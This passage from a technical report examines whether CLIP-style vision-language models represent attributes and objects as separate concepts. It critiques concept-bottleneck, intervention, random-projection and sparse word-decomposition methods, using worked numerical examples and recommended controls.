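| MIT-States | attribute | 34.3% | 99.5% |
| MIT-States | object | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| MIT-States | both | 22.5% | 99.3% |
| CUB | each attribute | 37.6% | 96.5% |
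| CUB | all attributes of a species | 0.0% | 97.0% |

CLIP's classifier found the right object twice as often as the right attribute. Both rates are far above chance, since two concepts picked at random from the 360 would include a given one about 0.6% of the time. The classifier found both the right attribute and the right object 22.5% of the time, which is close to the product of the separate rates (23.5%), so attribute and object errors seem to be roughly independent.

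The 0% for CUB exaggerates the failure. Yun and colleagues attribute it to the requirement that a classifier get 28 categories of attribute right for every species. A classifier that matched each attribute 90% of the time, independently, would match all 28 for only about 5% of species, so the 37.6% for single attributes is more informative.

The weights do not support the idea that CLIP can't detect small parts of a bird. They matched the colour of the nape in 56.4% of cases, but the colour of the much larger wing in only 41.7%. Across colour attributes, Yun and colleagues found no strong relationship between a part's size and how often the weights matched.

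### Random directions are nearly as useful

Yun and colleagues tested whether high usefulness shows that the activations capture real concepts. They replaced the prompts with random directions by multiplying CLIP's 512-number image embedding by a fixed random matrix, then trained the same kind of composition model on the resulting meaningless activations.

| Input to the composition model | MIT-States test AUC |
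|---|---|
| Concept activations from prompts | 6.9 |
| Image embedding itself | 7.0 |
| Learned projection of the embedding | 6.2 |
| Random projection of the embedding | 6.2 |

Using the named concepts instead of random ones adds 0.7 points, so most of the usefulness comes from the image encoder, as Yun and colleagues acknowledge.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain why random directions work so well. Suppose that the embeddings lie in a subspace with m dimensions. Each embedding is then a = Uz, where the columns of U span the subspace and z contains m coordinates. A random matrix P with K rows turns it into K activations:

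c = Pa = (PU)z

If K is at least m, these activations determine z with probability one, and

z = (PU)⁺c

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which undoes the multiplication by PU. A linear classifier W on the original embeddings therefore gives

Wa = WU(PU)⁺c

The right-hand side is a linear classifier on the random activations that gives exactly the same answers. Real embeddings don't lie exactly in a small subspace, but if most of their variation does, the answers change little.

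Schmalwasser and colleagues found the same pattern on several image datasets. With a CLIP image encoder on CIFAR-100, a dataset of everyday photographs, accuracy rose and the error in reconstructing the embedding fell as the number of random directions increased. Concept bottlenecks with named concepts did only marginally better than random ones of the same size. A linear classifier on named concepts can therefore reconstruct the embedding without using the names, so its accuracy is almost no evidence about whether the concepts are right.

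### Problems with the intervention

Random directions undermine usefulness as evidence. The interpretability gap has separate problems with the labels, the scale of the inputs and the correlations between concepts.

#### The labels on CUB

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) points out that CUB's majority-vote labels give each species a unique list of attributes, so a classifier can identify the species by looking up the list. The oracle's 98.0% accuracy shows that these lists are distinct, but not that visible attributes are enough to identify a bird.

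To estimate how well birds can be identified from their visible attributes, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the original annotations, which one person made for each image. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds. A perfect observer might do better because the annotations contain errors, but 98% is an unrealistic standard. CLIP's classifier reached 52.6% using CLIP's own activations. The comparison is rough because Saralajew and colleagues used a reduced set of 112 attributes and a different set-up, but it suggests that CLIP's activations carry information about the species beyond the attributes they are named after.

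The species-level labels also make the intervention inaccurate. They agree with the annotations of individual images for only about 82% of image-attribute pairs, and for 84% when the annotator was certain. A classifier that relied only on what was visible would therefore receive "true" values that contradict the picture for nearly one attribute in five. In nearly two-thirds of the disagreements, the annotator saw an attribute that the species label marks as absent.

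#### The scale of the inputs

The composition model learns from similarity scores, but the intervention gives it zeros and ones. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) reports that CLIP's raw concept scores, which are cosine similarities multiplied by 100, lie between 10 and 30. On CIFAR-10, 90% of them fall between 11 and 19. An input of 1 corresponds to a score of 100 on this scale, far above the scores the classifier was trained on.

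Multiplying every activation by the same factor can leave the ranking of the classes unchanged, but it can change the ranking if the classifier also depends on a constant. Suppose the activations for "red wing" and "black body" are always 0.3 when the feature is present and 0.2 when it is absent. A classifier adds the two and answers "red-winged blackbird" if the sum exceeds 0.55.

| Bird | Sum of activations | Answer | Sum of true values | Answer |
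|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wing and black body | 0.6 | yes | 2 | yes |
| Black body only | 0.5 | no | 1 | yes |
| Red wing only | 0.5 | no | 1 | yes |

This classifier uses exactly the right concepts and is always right on its own activations, but the intervention makes it misclassify two of the three birds. Replacing the true values with 0.3 and 0.2, the typical activations for "present" and "absent", would restore the correct answers.

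On CUB, Yun and colleagues used a standard logistic regression, which by default adds a constant to each class's score. A classifier without this constant can still get one from the activations. If every activation has a baseline of 0.15, each class's score includes 0.15 times the sum of its weights, whatever the image. Full intervention removes this amount, but partial intervention keeps most of it because most concepts are absent from any one image and keep their predicted activations. The better scores under partial intervention may therefore come partly from the restored baseline, not only from reliance on irrelevant concepts. On CUB, the untouched activations also still carry information about the species, as activations along random directions would.

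The results for different versions of CLIP add to the doubt.

| CLIP image encoder | AUC with own activations | AUC under full intervention |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.0 | 7.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 4.1 | 15.0 |
| ViT-B/32 | 6.9 | 30.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 8.0 | 8.2 |

Yun and colleagues conclude that larger models don't capture primitive concepts any better. But of the four models, ViT-L/14 has the best activations for recognition and almost the worst score under intervention. It seems unlikely that the model became much worse at representing "ripe" and "apple" while becoming better at recognizing ripe apples. A difference in the scale or baseline of its activations could also explain the low score, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

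The wording of the prompts also matters more for the intervention than for recognition. Under full intervention, CLIP ViT-B/32 averaged 39.9 over seven other templates, with a standard deviation of 3.0, compared with 30.0 for the original wording. Combining all seven raised it to 47.7. The AUC with the model's own activations stayed at about 7 throughout. The prompts therefore explain part of the original gap. *Pre-Trained Vision-Language Models Learn Discoverable Visual Concepts* (Zang et al., 2025) reports that these models do learn accurate visual concepts when the concepts are selected more carefully.

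Yun and colleagues acknowledge a different problem with calibration, which they illustrate with two hypothetical models. For a red bird, model A gives "red" an activation of 1 and "black" an activation of 0. Model B gives 0.8 and 0.2, and for a black bird it gives 0.2 and 0.8. The composition models trained on A and B can learn the same weights, 1 for "red" and 0 for "black" when the bird is red, and the reverse when it is black. A and B then get the same score under intervention, although A's activations are more accurate. The test is too lenient here because it examines only the weights, whereas it is too harsh in the example with the threshold of 0.55. Yun and colleagues suggest adjusting the activations after prediction, but leave this to future work.

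#### Correlated concepts

When two activations rise and fall together, the training data cannot determine how to divide the weight between them. Suppose "red wing" and "green" have identical activations in every training image. Weights of (0.8, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 0.8) on the two concepts then produce the same scores and accuracy. But full intervention on a red-winged blackbird sets "red wing" to 1 and "green" to 0, so the two concepts together contribute 0.8, 0.4 or 0 to the score, depending on the weights.

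When concepts have similar activations, the usual penalty on large weights spreads the weight evenly among them. Yun and colleagues applied such a penalty on CUB, which may have moved some weight from true attributes to other concepts. The penalty also affects weight matching. A concept whose activation varies little needs a large weight to have any influence, so the largest weights may not belong to the most influential concepts unless all the activations have the same spread.

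The oracle's result partly answers this objection. The oracle learned from the true attribute labels, including any correlations among them in the datasets, and its weights still matched almost perfectly, so those correlations alone can't explain CLIP's low match rates. Any extra correlation must come from the activations, for instance because CLIP gives similar scores to similar prompts. Such correlation is a shortcoming of the activations as a way to read individual concepts, even if the image embedding contains more precise information.

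### Conclusions that survive

The random-projection result still holds, and Schmalwasser and colleagues have since confirmed it on other datasets. Good recognition from activations of named concepts does not show that the model represents those concepts or that the classifier uses them.

Prompting these early models also seems to have measured objects better than attributes, without giving clean, separate measurements of primitive concepts. The weight matching on MIT-States supports this without using zeros and ones as inputs to CLIP's classifier. The size of the difference between objects and attributes is less certain, because MIT-States attribute labels are unreliable and activations for attributes may vary less than those for objects.

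The test depends on three components: the image embedding, the text prompts that turn it into activations, and the classifier trained on those activations. A failure in any of them produces a gap, so the gap doesn't establish the broader claim that vision-language models "do not learn" primitive concepts. The image embedding could contain a good direction for "ripe" that the prompt "this is ripe" misses, just as ideal words outperformed single-word prompts in the experiments by Trager and colleagues.

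The fall from 52.6% to 8.0% on CUB is the most striking result and one of the hardest to interpret. Reliance on the wrong attributes probably contributes, but species-level labels, the change of scale and correlated activations could too. A rerun could remove much of this ambiguity by using labels for individual images and replacing each activation with its average value when the concept is present or absent. It could also put all activations on a common scale before training, so that the weights are comparable.

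### Related tests from 2025 and 2026

Debole and Passerini (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, examined bottlenecks that learn their concepts from a vision-language model instead of from experts. They found that the model's labels can differ considerably from expert labels, depending on the task, and that bottlenecks that predicted concepts accurately did not reliably score well on other measures of concept quality.

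#### Giving predicted concepts to the true rule

Schmalwasser and colleagues gave predicted concepts to the true rule, reversing Yun and colleagues' intervention, which gave true concepts to a learned rule. They used Elements, a set of synthetic pictures of objects, such as a red striped square, whose shape, colour and texture are all known. A small convolutional network supplied the embeddings, and a vision-language model labelled the training pictures with concepts. The team then trained a concept layer to reproduce those labels.

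| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Accuracy with learned rule | Accuracy with true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% flipped at random | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

A learned rule reached almost perfect accuracy in every case, which hid large differences between the concepts. With CLIP's labels, accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.54 when the true rule replaced the learned one. Random errors in even a quarter of the labels did little harm, so the errors in CLIP's labels must be systematic.

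Grounding DINO, a model that locates objects from a text description, had the best concept accuracy of the three vision-language models, but when the true rule was applied to its concept predictions, it did little better than guessing among the 36 classes. Schmalwasser and colleagues observed that it often failed to detect concepts that were present. Most concepts are absent from any given image, so a method that rarely detects a concept can have high concept accuracy and still miss the concepts that identify the object.

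The reversed test avoids giving a trained classifier unfamiliar inputs, but it can create a similar mismatch for the true rule, which assumes well-calibrated concepts. This may have happened with DINOv3's labels. The true rule reached 0.78 although the concept accuracy was only 0.58, so the activations probably ranked the concepts better than their thresholded accuracy suggests. Elements also consists of geometric shapes on a white background, unlike most of the photographs CLIP was trained on. CLIP only supplied the labels here, so the result is not direct evidence about the structure of its image embeddings.

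#### Changing the image instead of the activations

A third approach changes the picture instead of the activations. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of a bird that an attribute refers to, such as the wing for "red wing", and measured how far the attribute's score fell. They compared this fall with the effect of blurring a random area. The classifier computes its activations from the altered picture, so researchers don't need to insert zeros and ones.

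They applied this to a concept embedding model, a bottleneck that represents each concept by a vector as well as a score. Blurring the relevant part lowered the concept's score, which ranges from 0 to 1, by 0.034 on average, only 0.017 more than blurring a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. The model was using the blurred part to identify the bird, even though the concept scores barely changed.

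A second model computed each score from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, which showed where the evidence came from. When it was trained on species-level labels, its scores for attributes of the body, wings and tail often came from the head, the part that best identifies the species. The strongest response lay close to the correct part for 80% of head attributes but only 18% of body attributes. With labels for individual images, the figures were 59% and 46%. A "red wing" score can therefore be accurate without measuring the wing, and the training labels can be the cause.

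Both of these models learned their concepts from labelled bird images, and Saralajew and colleagues did not test CLIP. The method would be easy to apply to CLIP by blurring the wing in a photograph and checking whether the model's similarity to "red wing" falls more than its similarity to other prompts. It suits attributes with a definite location, but "ripe" or "old" usually describes the whole object, and blurring the whole object would remove the evidence for both the noun and the adjective.

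## How the choice and wording of concepts change the result

The wording of the prompts affected CLIP's score under intervention, and the choice of concepts can matter even more. Zang and colleagues tried to find out why CLIP appeared to have primitive concepts with one list of bird attributes but not with another.

### Two lists with opposite results

Yun and colleagues used the attributes that bird experts had chosen for CUB. In *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, Menon and Vondrick (2022) instead asked GPT-3 which visual features distinguish each class in a photo, and received descriptions of colours, shapes, parts, counts and relationships. Their prompts for CLIP join the class name to one description, as in "California Gull, which has a long, black tail". The score for a class is the average similarity between the image and that class's prompts. The best-matching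 descriptions serve as an explanation of the answer. These descriptions fitted the recognised classes well enough to suggest that CLIP detects tails and wing colours.

Zang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to errors on both sides. The GPT-3 descriptions can give a false positive because the class name alone can produce a high score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photograph of a gull scores 0.25 for "California Gull" and 0.20 for "Gentoo Penguin", and that any description adds between 0 and 0.02. Every gull prompt then beats every penguin prompt. The prompt about the black tail therefore scores highly even if CLIP has no direction for black tails.

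The expert attributes can give a false negative. "Crested head pattern" is a birdwatcher's phrase, and CLIP may represent crests without associating them with that phrase. Language models also generate concepts that can't be seen in a picture, such as "a nocturnal bird". A low score for either phrase is weak evidence of what the image embedding contains.

### Shuffled descriptions and missing names

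Zang and colleagues measured the effect of the class name by comparing four kinds of prompt on nine datasets: the name alone, the name with GPT-3's descriptions, the name with randomly shuffled descriptions, and the descriptions without the name. The figures are percentages of images that CLIP classified correctly without training on the datasets.

| Dataset | Name | Name + descriptions | Name + shuffled descriptions | Descriptions only |
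|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 71.6 | 75.0 | 70.1 | 22.1 |
| Food | 91.8 | 92.4 | 91.6 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.9 | 77.7 | 75.4 | 30.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.2 | 96.6 | 95.0 | 70.7 |
| CUB | 63.1 | 63.5 | 62.1 | 5.3 |
| Flowers | 77.4 | 78.9 | 78.7 | 7.0 |
| Stanford Cars | 77.3 | 77.6 | 76.5 | 3.2 |
| Aircraft | 36.1 | 37.4 | 36.0 | 1.6 |
| Oxford Pets | 93.5 | 92.2 | 92.4 | 6.4 |

Correct descriptions beat shuffled ones by only 1.5 points on average. On Flowers, shuffled descriptions gave almost all the improvement over the name alone that correct ones did, so the extra words helped even when they were wrong. The largest difference, 4.9 points on ImageNet, may not come from detecting the described features, because a description can also clarify an ambiguous name such as "crane".

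Removing the names cut average accuracy from 77% to 17%. This confirms that most of the accuracy came from the names, but it doesn't show that CLIP fails to detect the features, because the score weights every description equally, even those that fit many birds, such as yellow legs or a white belly. Some phrases also have higher similarity than others to all images, which favours the classes they describe. Even so, the descriptions alone reached about ten times chance (0.5%) on CUB, though they barely exceeded chance on Aircraft.

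### Finding concepts that CLIP can recognise

Zang and colleagues then looked for concepts that avoid both errors. Their five-step procedure starts from Conceptual Captions, a collection of three million captioned web images.

1. Parse each caption and extract the nouns that act as subject or object, together with compounds such as "king penguin" and adjective-noun phrases such as "black dog".
2. Ask a language model which visual features distinguish each of these objects, and pool the answers into one list. The pooled concepts can apply to many objects, and the prompts leave out the object's name.
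3. Rank the concepts by how well CLIP and the language model agree about them, and keep the best.
4. For a particular dataset, ask the language model whether each class usually has each concept. Discard concepts that no class has, and favour those that CLIP recognises well and that many classes share.
5. Fine-tune CLIP's final projection layers so that the concept activations fit the language model's table of classes and concepts.

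The ranking in step 3 uses mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

I(c) = Σ P(x, y) log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

For a concept c, x is CLIP's similarity between the concept and an image, and y is 1 if the language model labels the concept as relevant to the object in the caption and 0 otherwise. Suppose "white belly" is relevant to half the images, and its similarity is high for 90% of those and 10% of the rest. The mutual information between x and y is then 0.53 bits. For "fish-eating", the similarity might be high equally often for relevant and irrelevant images, in which case the mutual information would be zero.

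Mutual information does not depend on the direction of the relationship. If CLIP gave "white belly" a high similarity for 10% of the relevant images and 90% of the rest, the result would still be 0.53 bits. A researcher should also check that the similarity is higher when the concept is relevant.

A more serious problem is that y describes the kind of object, not the individual picture. A prompt without the class name can still rank highly because CLIP associates the words "white belly" with penguins and gulls, even if it never responds to the belly. Ruling this out requires pictures of the same kind of object with and without the attribute, which the ranking doesn't use.

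Step 5 needs no human labels. CLIP first classifies the training images using the class names, and its guesses serve as labels. Each class's score is the sum of the activations of the concepts that the language model assigns to that class. Training adjusts the projection layers until these scores reproduce CLIP's guesses.

### What the evaluations measure

People judged 100 concepts per dataset from each method on whether they were visual and free of class names. The methods included LaBo and LM4CV, two earlier concept bottlenecks that also use a language model.

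| Method | Free of class names (%) | Visual (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LaBo | 65.5 | 66.8 |
| LM4CV | 82.3 | 73.8 |
| Zang and colleagues | 92.3 | 85.5 |

The selection therefore reduced both kinds of bad prompt, although some differences from LM4CV were not statistically significant on individual datasets. The selected concepts also gave better classification. With 200 concepts on CUB and no fine-tuning, a linear classifier reached 83.2% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for LaBo and 77.5% for LM4CV. This higher accuracy is weak evidence about the concepts, since random directions can support nearly the same accuracy as named ones.

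Zang and colleagues therefore used three further measures. "Interpretability" is accuracy under an intervention like that of Yun and colleagues, with the language model's table as the ground truth. "Precision" is the share of the most influential concepts that human judges accept as describing the image. For "thoroughness", judges choose the visible concepts from the language model's list, and the score is the share of these that appear among the most influential concepts. For precision and thoroughness, three judges examined each of 100 correctly classified images per dataset.

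| Dataset | Interpretability before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 21.9 | 32.3 |
| Food | 55.7 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.8 | 78.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
| CUB | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Flowers | 27.6 | 48.5 |

On ImageNet, fine-tuning also raised precision from 44.0% to 65.7% and thoroughness from 49.6% to 71.9%. On CUB, concepts drawn at random from a language model's proposals scored 3.6 for interpretability, 24.2 for precision and 27.0 for thoroughness, while the selected concepts scored 44.6, 67.3 and 71.0. The 44.6 matches the score after fine-tuning, so some of the gap between random and selected concepts seems to come from fine-tuning rather than selection.

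The human scores have limits too. Pairs of judges agreed on 69.4% of the answers, compared with the 50% expected from random answers. A classifier can also score well on precision by recognising a gull by any means and then listing features that gulls usually have, because the judges will accept most of them.

### Selection and fine-tuning change the question

The original question was whether CLIP, as trained, represents attributes such as bill shape. Choosing concepts that CLIP recognises well answers only the easier question of whether it represents some visual concepts, and can't show which attributes CLIP fails to represent. A researcher studying bill shape can fairly reword "needle-shaped bill" as "long thin beak", but replacing it with "white belly" would test a different attribute.

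Fine-tuning also makes the interpretability score partly circular, because the language model's table is both the training target and the ground truth for the intervention. Testing on new classes is the best way to answer this objection. When Zang and colleagues fine-tuned on some bird species and tested on others, interpretability rose by 18.3 points and precision by 7.9. When they trained on ImageNet and tested on CUB, the gains were 7.0 and 10.3 points, respectively. The fine-tuned layers had therefore learned something that transfers, but these gains were still measured on a modified model.

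For the original CLIP, the relevant scores are those from before fine-tuning. Its interpretability of 25.5% on CUB is well above chance and above the 8.0% that Yun and colleagues found, though the two experiments used different CLIP versions, concepts and truth tables. On ImageNet, fewer than half of the most influential concepts described the picture. These results suggest that tests using expert wording underestimated what CLIP can recognise, and that even well-chosen prompts don't reliably identify individual concepts. They don't justify the stronger claim that pre-trained models learn accurate and thorough concepts, since the best scores came after more training.

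### Writing an image embedding as a sum of words

For both lists, someone had to decide in advance which concepts were relevant. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, instead start from a general vocabulary and use an optimiser to select the words for each picture. The vocabulary contains the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400m, a large web dataset used to train many versions of CLIP.

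CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy different regions of the space, so a sum of text embeddings can't reach an image embedding directly. SpLiCE first subtracts the average image embedding from the image and the average vocabulary embedding from each word, then rescales every vector to length one. If z is the resulting image vector and the columns of C are the words, it finds the weights w that minimise

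‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ Σ wᵢ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0

The first term favors an accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes the total weight. A word receives weight only if its dot product with the unexplained part of z reaches λ. In practice, 5 to 20 words receive weight. Bhalla and colleagues exclude negative weights because the negative of a concept such as "tiger" has no clear meaning.

A dictionary of 15,000 random vectors often reconstructed the embeddings about as closely as the words did, but the words preserved CLIP's classification accuracy much better. Random directions worked well in concept bottlenecks, which train a new classifier on the weights. They fail here because CLIP compares the reconstructed embedding directly with the class prompts, so an error in the reconstruction can change the predicted class.

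This makes the control more informative, but the vocabulary can reintroduce the class name. Common class names such as "dog" are vocabulary words, and a sum that contains the right name will be classified correctly whatever its other words are. ImageNet accuracy rose significantly when Bhalla and colleagues added the class names to the vocabulary. They explain that many of ImageNet's animal species are hard to describe in one or two common words.

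### "Red" plus "apple", or "red apple"?

A SpLiCE vocabulary can contain "red", "apple" and "red apple" at once. To limit duplication, Bhalla and colleagues remove any phrase whose embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average of its words' embeddings. The optimiser may still choose a remaining phrase over its separate words, even when the image embedding combines the attribute and object additively.

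A calculation made for this report illustrates the problem. Let "red" and "apple" be perpendicular vectors of length one, and let the image embedding point exactly along their sum. Let "red apple" have a cosine of 0.9 with that sum, just low enough to stay in the vocabulary, with the rest of the phrase vector perpendicular to both words. Minimising the formula above gives these weights:

| Penalty λ | "red" | "apple" | "red apple" |
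|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The image is additive in every row. The phrase gains weight as the penalty rises because one phrase incurs a smaller penalty than two words, even though it fits the image less well. A sum containing only "red apple" therefore doesn't show that the model has a conjunctive representation.

A vocabulary of only primitive concepts can cause the opposite mistake, because the sum can then contain only primitive concepts. Even in the extreme conjunctive case, where the model has no separate parts for "red" and "cube", a method restricted to the average directions for those two concepts would represent a red cube as their sum.

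SpLiCE's decompositions contain both single words and phrases. For the ImageNet class "curly-coated retriever", it returned "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog", so the colour appeared only as part of a phrase. Bhalla and colleagues also found that nouns received far more weight than adjectives on every dataset. They suggest that a noun can convey an attribute, as "lemon" conveys both "yellow" and "fruit". The embedding may therefore represent yellow even when "yellow" is not in the list.

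Sometimes an attribute does get its own entry. In photographs of cars from 1991 to 2012, the weight on "yellow" roughly followed the true share of yellow cars from year to year. In a test on portraits, setting the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero reduced accuracy at detecting glasses from 0.88 to 0.69, while accuracy at classifying gender changed only from 0.97 to 0.96. These results show that some attributes can be edited in the sum of words, but not that the original embedding adds the same direction for "yellow" to a car and to a lemon.

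SpLiCE's test of linearity does not settle this either. Bhalla and colleagues placed two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and found that the combined image's embedding was close to the average of the two pictures' embeddings, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.76 on MIT-States. But combining two complete pictures is different from combining an attribute with an object, because the attribute has to appear on the object itself, as red does on a red apple.

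### What the methods of 2026 change

Three methods from 2026 address weaknesses of SpLiCE, including its separate optimisation for each picture. GRACE, by Peirone and colleagues, learns one mapping from embeddings to concept weights for a whole dataset. It is trained to preserve the similarities between pictures after reconstruction, rather than to reproduce every embedding exactly. An additional training term favours similar weights for pictures from the same category.

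GRACE's weights had an average rank correlation of 0.563 with people's ratings of how similar pairs of videos were, compared with 0.509 for SpLiCE. SpLiCE did better on the similarity of the main objects, at 0.621 against 0.586. GRACE also separated activities such as cooking and sport much more cleanly. A classifier needed about 28 concepts to identify the activity from GRACE's weights and 633 from SpLiCE's, although SpLiCE gave the more accurate predictions. This separation is between kinds of scene, so it doesn't show whether GRACE separates "red" from "apple". Peirone and colleagues also don't claim that the concepts GRACE reports cause the model's behaviour.

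Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, also replace the optimisation for each picture with one learned matrix, A. Its columns start as the text embeddings of concepts. For an image v and a class prompt t, written as row vectors, the score is

(vA) · (tA) = v A Aᵀ tᵀ

Each concept contributes one term to this sum, which equals the score exactly. Training balances keeping the columns near their original words against reproducing CLIP's predictions. The method stays close to CLIP's accuracy. On CUB, its combined score for familiar and new species was 0.465, compared with 0.474 for CLIP and 0.070 for SpLiCE, whose general vocabulary suits bird species poorly.

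However, high accuracy is very weak evidence that the concepts are named correctly. For any rotation R of the concept space, replacing A with AR leaves every score unchanged, because RRᵀ is the identity matrix. The rotation mixes "feathers", "metal" and "sky" in every column, yet the contributions still add up exactly. Only the goal of staying near the original words prevents this mixing. As a result, when Ozdemir and colleagues gave more importance to CLIP's predictions, accuracy stayed high but unrelated concepts appeared in the explanations.

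SITH, which Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) present in *From Weights to Concepts*, describes CLIP's weights without using images. It takes the matrix each attention head uses to write information, splits it into separate directions, and describes each direction as a sparse sum of phrases, which can include both an attribute and an object. Gentile and colleagues point out that describing a direction for "a red apple" by its nearest word alone could give either "red" or "apple" and lose the other half.

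Their algorithm also favours phrases that resemble those already chosen, which makes the description more coherent. One direction's description included "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". These are easy to recognise as redness, although a telephone has no obvious connection to it. The preference for similar phrases could hide a real combination, because after choosing "red" the algorithm favours "scarlet" over "apple".

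### The size and source of the vocabulary

A larger vocabulary helps when the smaller one lacks the right word, but it also adds synonyms and phrases that can be selected in place of the separate attribute and object words. Bhalla and colleagues compared the 5,000 and 10,000 most common words from two caption collections. The larger lists improved classification but not reconstruction, and the choice of collection made almost no difference. Neither measure shows whether the extra words separate attributes from objects.

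Peirone and colleagues found a clearer effect on agreement with people:

| Vocabulary for videos | Number of concepts | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| All common nouns and verbs from captions | 2,139 | 0.563 |
| Reduced by removing redundant concepts | 343 | 0.514 |
| Reduced further | 79 | 0.421 |
| Related words merged by hand | 700 | 0.510 |
| Written by GPT-5.4 | 414 | 0.523 |

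Merging replaced "brush", "mop" and "scrub" with the single concept "clean". This hardly affected how accurately a video could be found from a description, but the unmerged list matched people's judgements better. The list's content matters as well as its length, since GPT-5.4's 414 concepts did slightly better than the 700 merged ones.

Peirone and colleagues describe GRACE as robust to the choice of vocabulary. On ImageNet, results with two vocabularies differed by less than a point, but on photographs of flowers, replacing concepts from ImageNet captions with those from LAION lowered accuracy from 32.1% to 25.1%. A vocabulary that works on general images should therefore be checked again on a specialised dataset.

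### Choosing concepts and controls

A study of whether a model represents attributes and objects separately can avoid most of these problems with the following steps.

1. Fix the attributes of interest before computing any scores. Try several ordinary wordings for each and report how much the result varies. Keep attributes that the model fails to recognise in the results.
2. Remove class names and words that identify a single class. Ask people whether each remaining concept is visible in individual images.
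3. Test each attribute on the same kind of object with and without it, such as ripe and unripe bananas, then repeat the test on another object. Avoid prompts such as "not ripe" as the negative case. Bhalla and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.87 between CLIP's embeddings of a concept and of the same concept with "not" in front.
4. If class names must stay in the prompts, shuffle the descriptions among the classes. Only the difference between correct and shuffled descriptions can count as evidence for the concepts.
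5. Replace the concepts with the same number of random words, such as "invoice" and "Thursday" for birds. Use the same template and train the same classifier, then repeat with many random draws. If the accuracy stays the same, it doesn't depend on what the chosen concepts mean.
6. Run a second control with random vectors. Text embeddings resemble one another more than random vectors do, so a list of words may carry less information about the image than the same number of random vectors. Comparing the chosen concepts with random words keeps this difference from distorting the result.
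7. When people rate explanations, include lists of typical features for the predicted class that ignore the particular image. A method should beat these lists before anyone credits it with detecting the features.
8. For a sparse sum of words, repeat the analysis with and without two-word phrases and with several penalties. Group synonyms before comparing weights, so that "scarlet" and "crimson" count towards "red".
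9. Select concepts on one set of images and evaluate them on another. If the method fine-tunes the model, report the results before and after, and use only the former to describe the original model.

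## Comparing directions found without labels against the reference

SpLiCE starts from a list of words, so every direction already has a name, whereas PCA, clustering and dictionary learning use only the embeddings and return directions without names. To check whether an unlabelled method has recovered "red", a researcher needs pictures with known colours, a rule for deciding which direction counts as "red", and a measure of how good the match is. Stein and colleagues made this comparison for CLIP.

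The team used 1,001 CLEVR pictures in three colours and three shapes, and 261 bird photographs from CUB. According to DebugML's *compositional concepts*, the team's own summary, each bird in the subset is black, brown or white, and small, medium or large. Each dataset therefore has six primitive concepts, and the reference direction for each concept is its centred average.

Stein and colleagues took directions from four standard methods: PCA, k-means, dictionary learning and semi-non-negative matrix factorisation (semi-NMF), which expresses each embedding as a sum of directions with non-negative weights. Random directions show what a method with no information would score.

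### Matching a direction to a label

A picture's score on a direction is again the cosine between the two. The ROC-AUC for "red" is the probability that a randomly chosen picture of a red object scores higher than a randomly chosen picture of an object of another colour. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. For each labelled concept, Stein and colleagues report the highest ROC-AUC among a method's directions.

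Taking the highest value favours methods that return many directions, especially if the same pictures are used to choose a direction and to score it. One direction can also match several labels. If a method returns a direction for red cubes and none for redness, that direction may be the best available match for both "red" and "cube". The sign of a PCA direction is arbitrary, but it affects the score. A direction that points exactly away from "red" has a ROC-AUC of 0, although reversing it would give a perfect detector.

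### Three measures of agreement

The simplest measure is the cosine between each matched direction and its reference direction, averaged over the primitive concepts.

The second measure tests whether the scores for the parts predict the combination. For "red cube", Stein and colleagues train a linear classifier on the scores for "red" and "cube", then rank all pictures by its output. For each picture of a red cube, they compute the share of pictures ranked up to and including it that show red cubes. The average of these shares is the average precision. If there are two red cubes, ranked first and third, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. The combination precision is the mean of the average precision over all combinations.

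The third measure is the error that remains after rebuilding each embedding from the directions of its true concepts:

error = min (1/n) Σ ‖z − Σ w(z, c) R(c)‖, with every w(z, c) ≥ 0

Here z is one of n embeddings, R(c) is the direction for concept c, and the inner sum runs only over concepts in the picture's label. For a red cube, the sum can include "red" and "cube" but not "blue". Each picture has its own weights, so the measure is more lenient than the R² of the additive fit, which adds the same vector for "red" to every red object. The error is in the units of the embedding and can't be compared across datasets.

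### Directions that separate perfectly and still fail to compose

Stein and colleagues use a drawing of red and blue cubes and spheres to show why the ROC-AUC is not enough. The numbers here are invented to reproduce that drawing. In the square from the earlier worked example, the red cube is at (1, 1), the red sphere at (1, −1), the blue cube at (−1, 1) and the blue sphere at (−1, −1). The true direction is (1, 0) for "red" and (0, 1) for "cube". Suppose a method returns the following tilted directions instead. The entries are dot products.

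| Direction found | Red cube | Red sphere | Blue cube | Blue sphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" (1, −0.8) | 0.2 | 1.8 | −1.8 | −0.2 |
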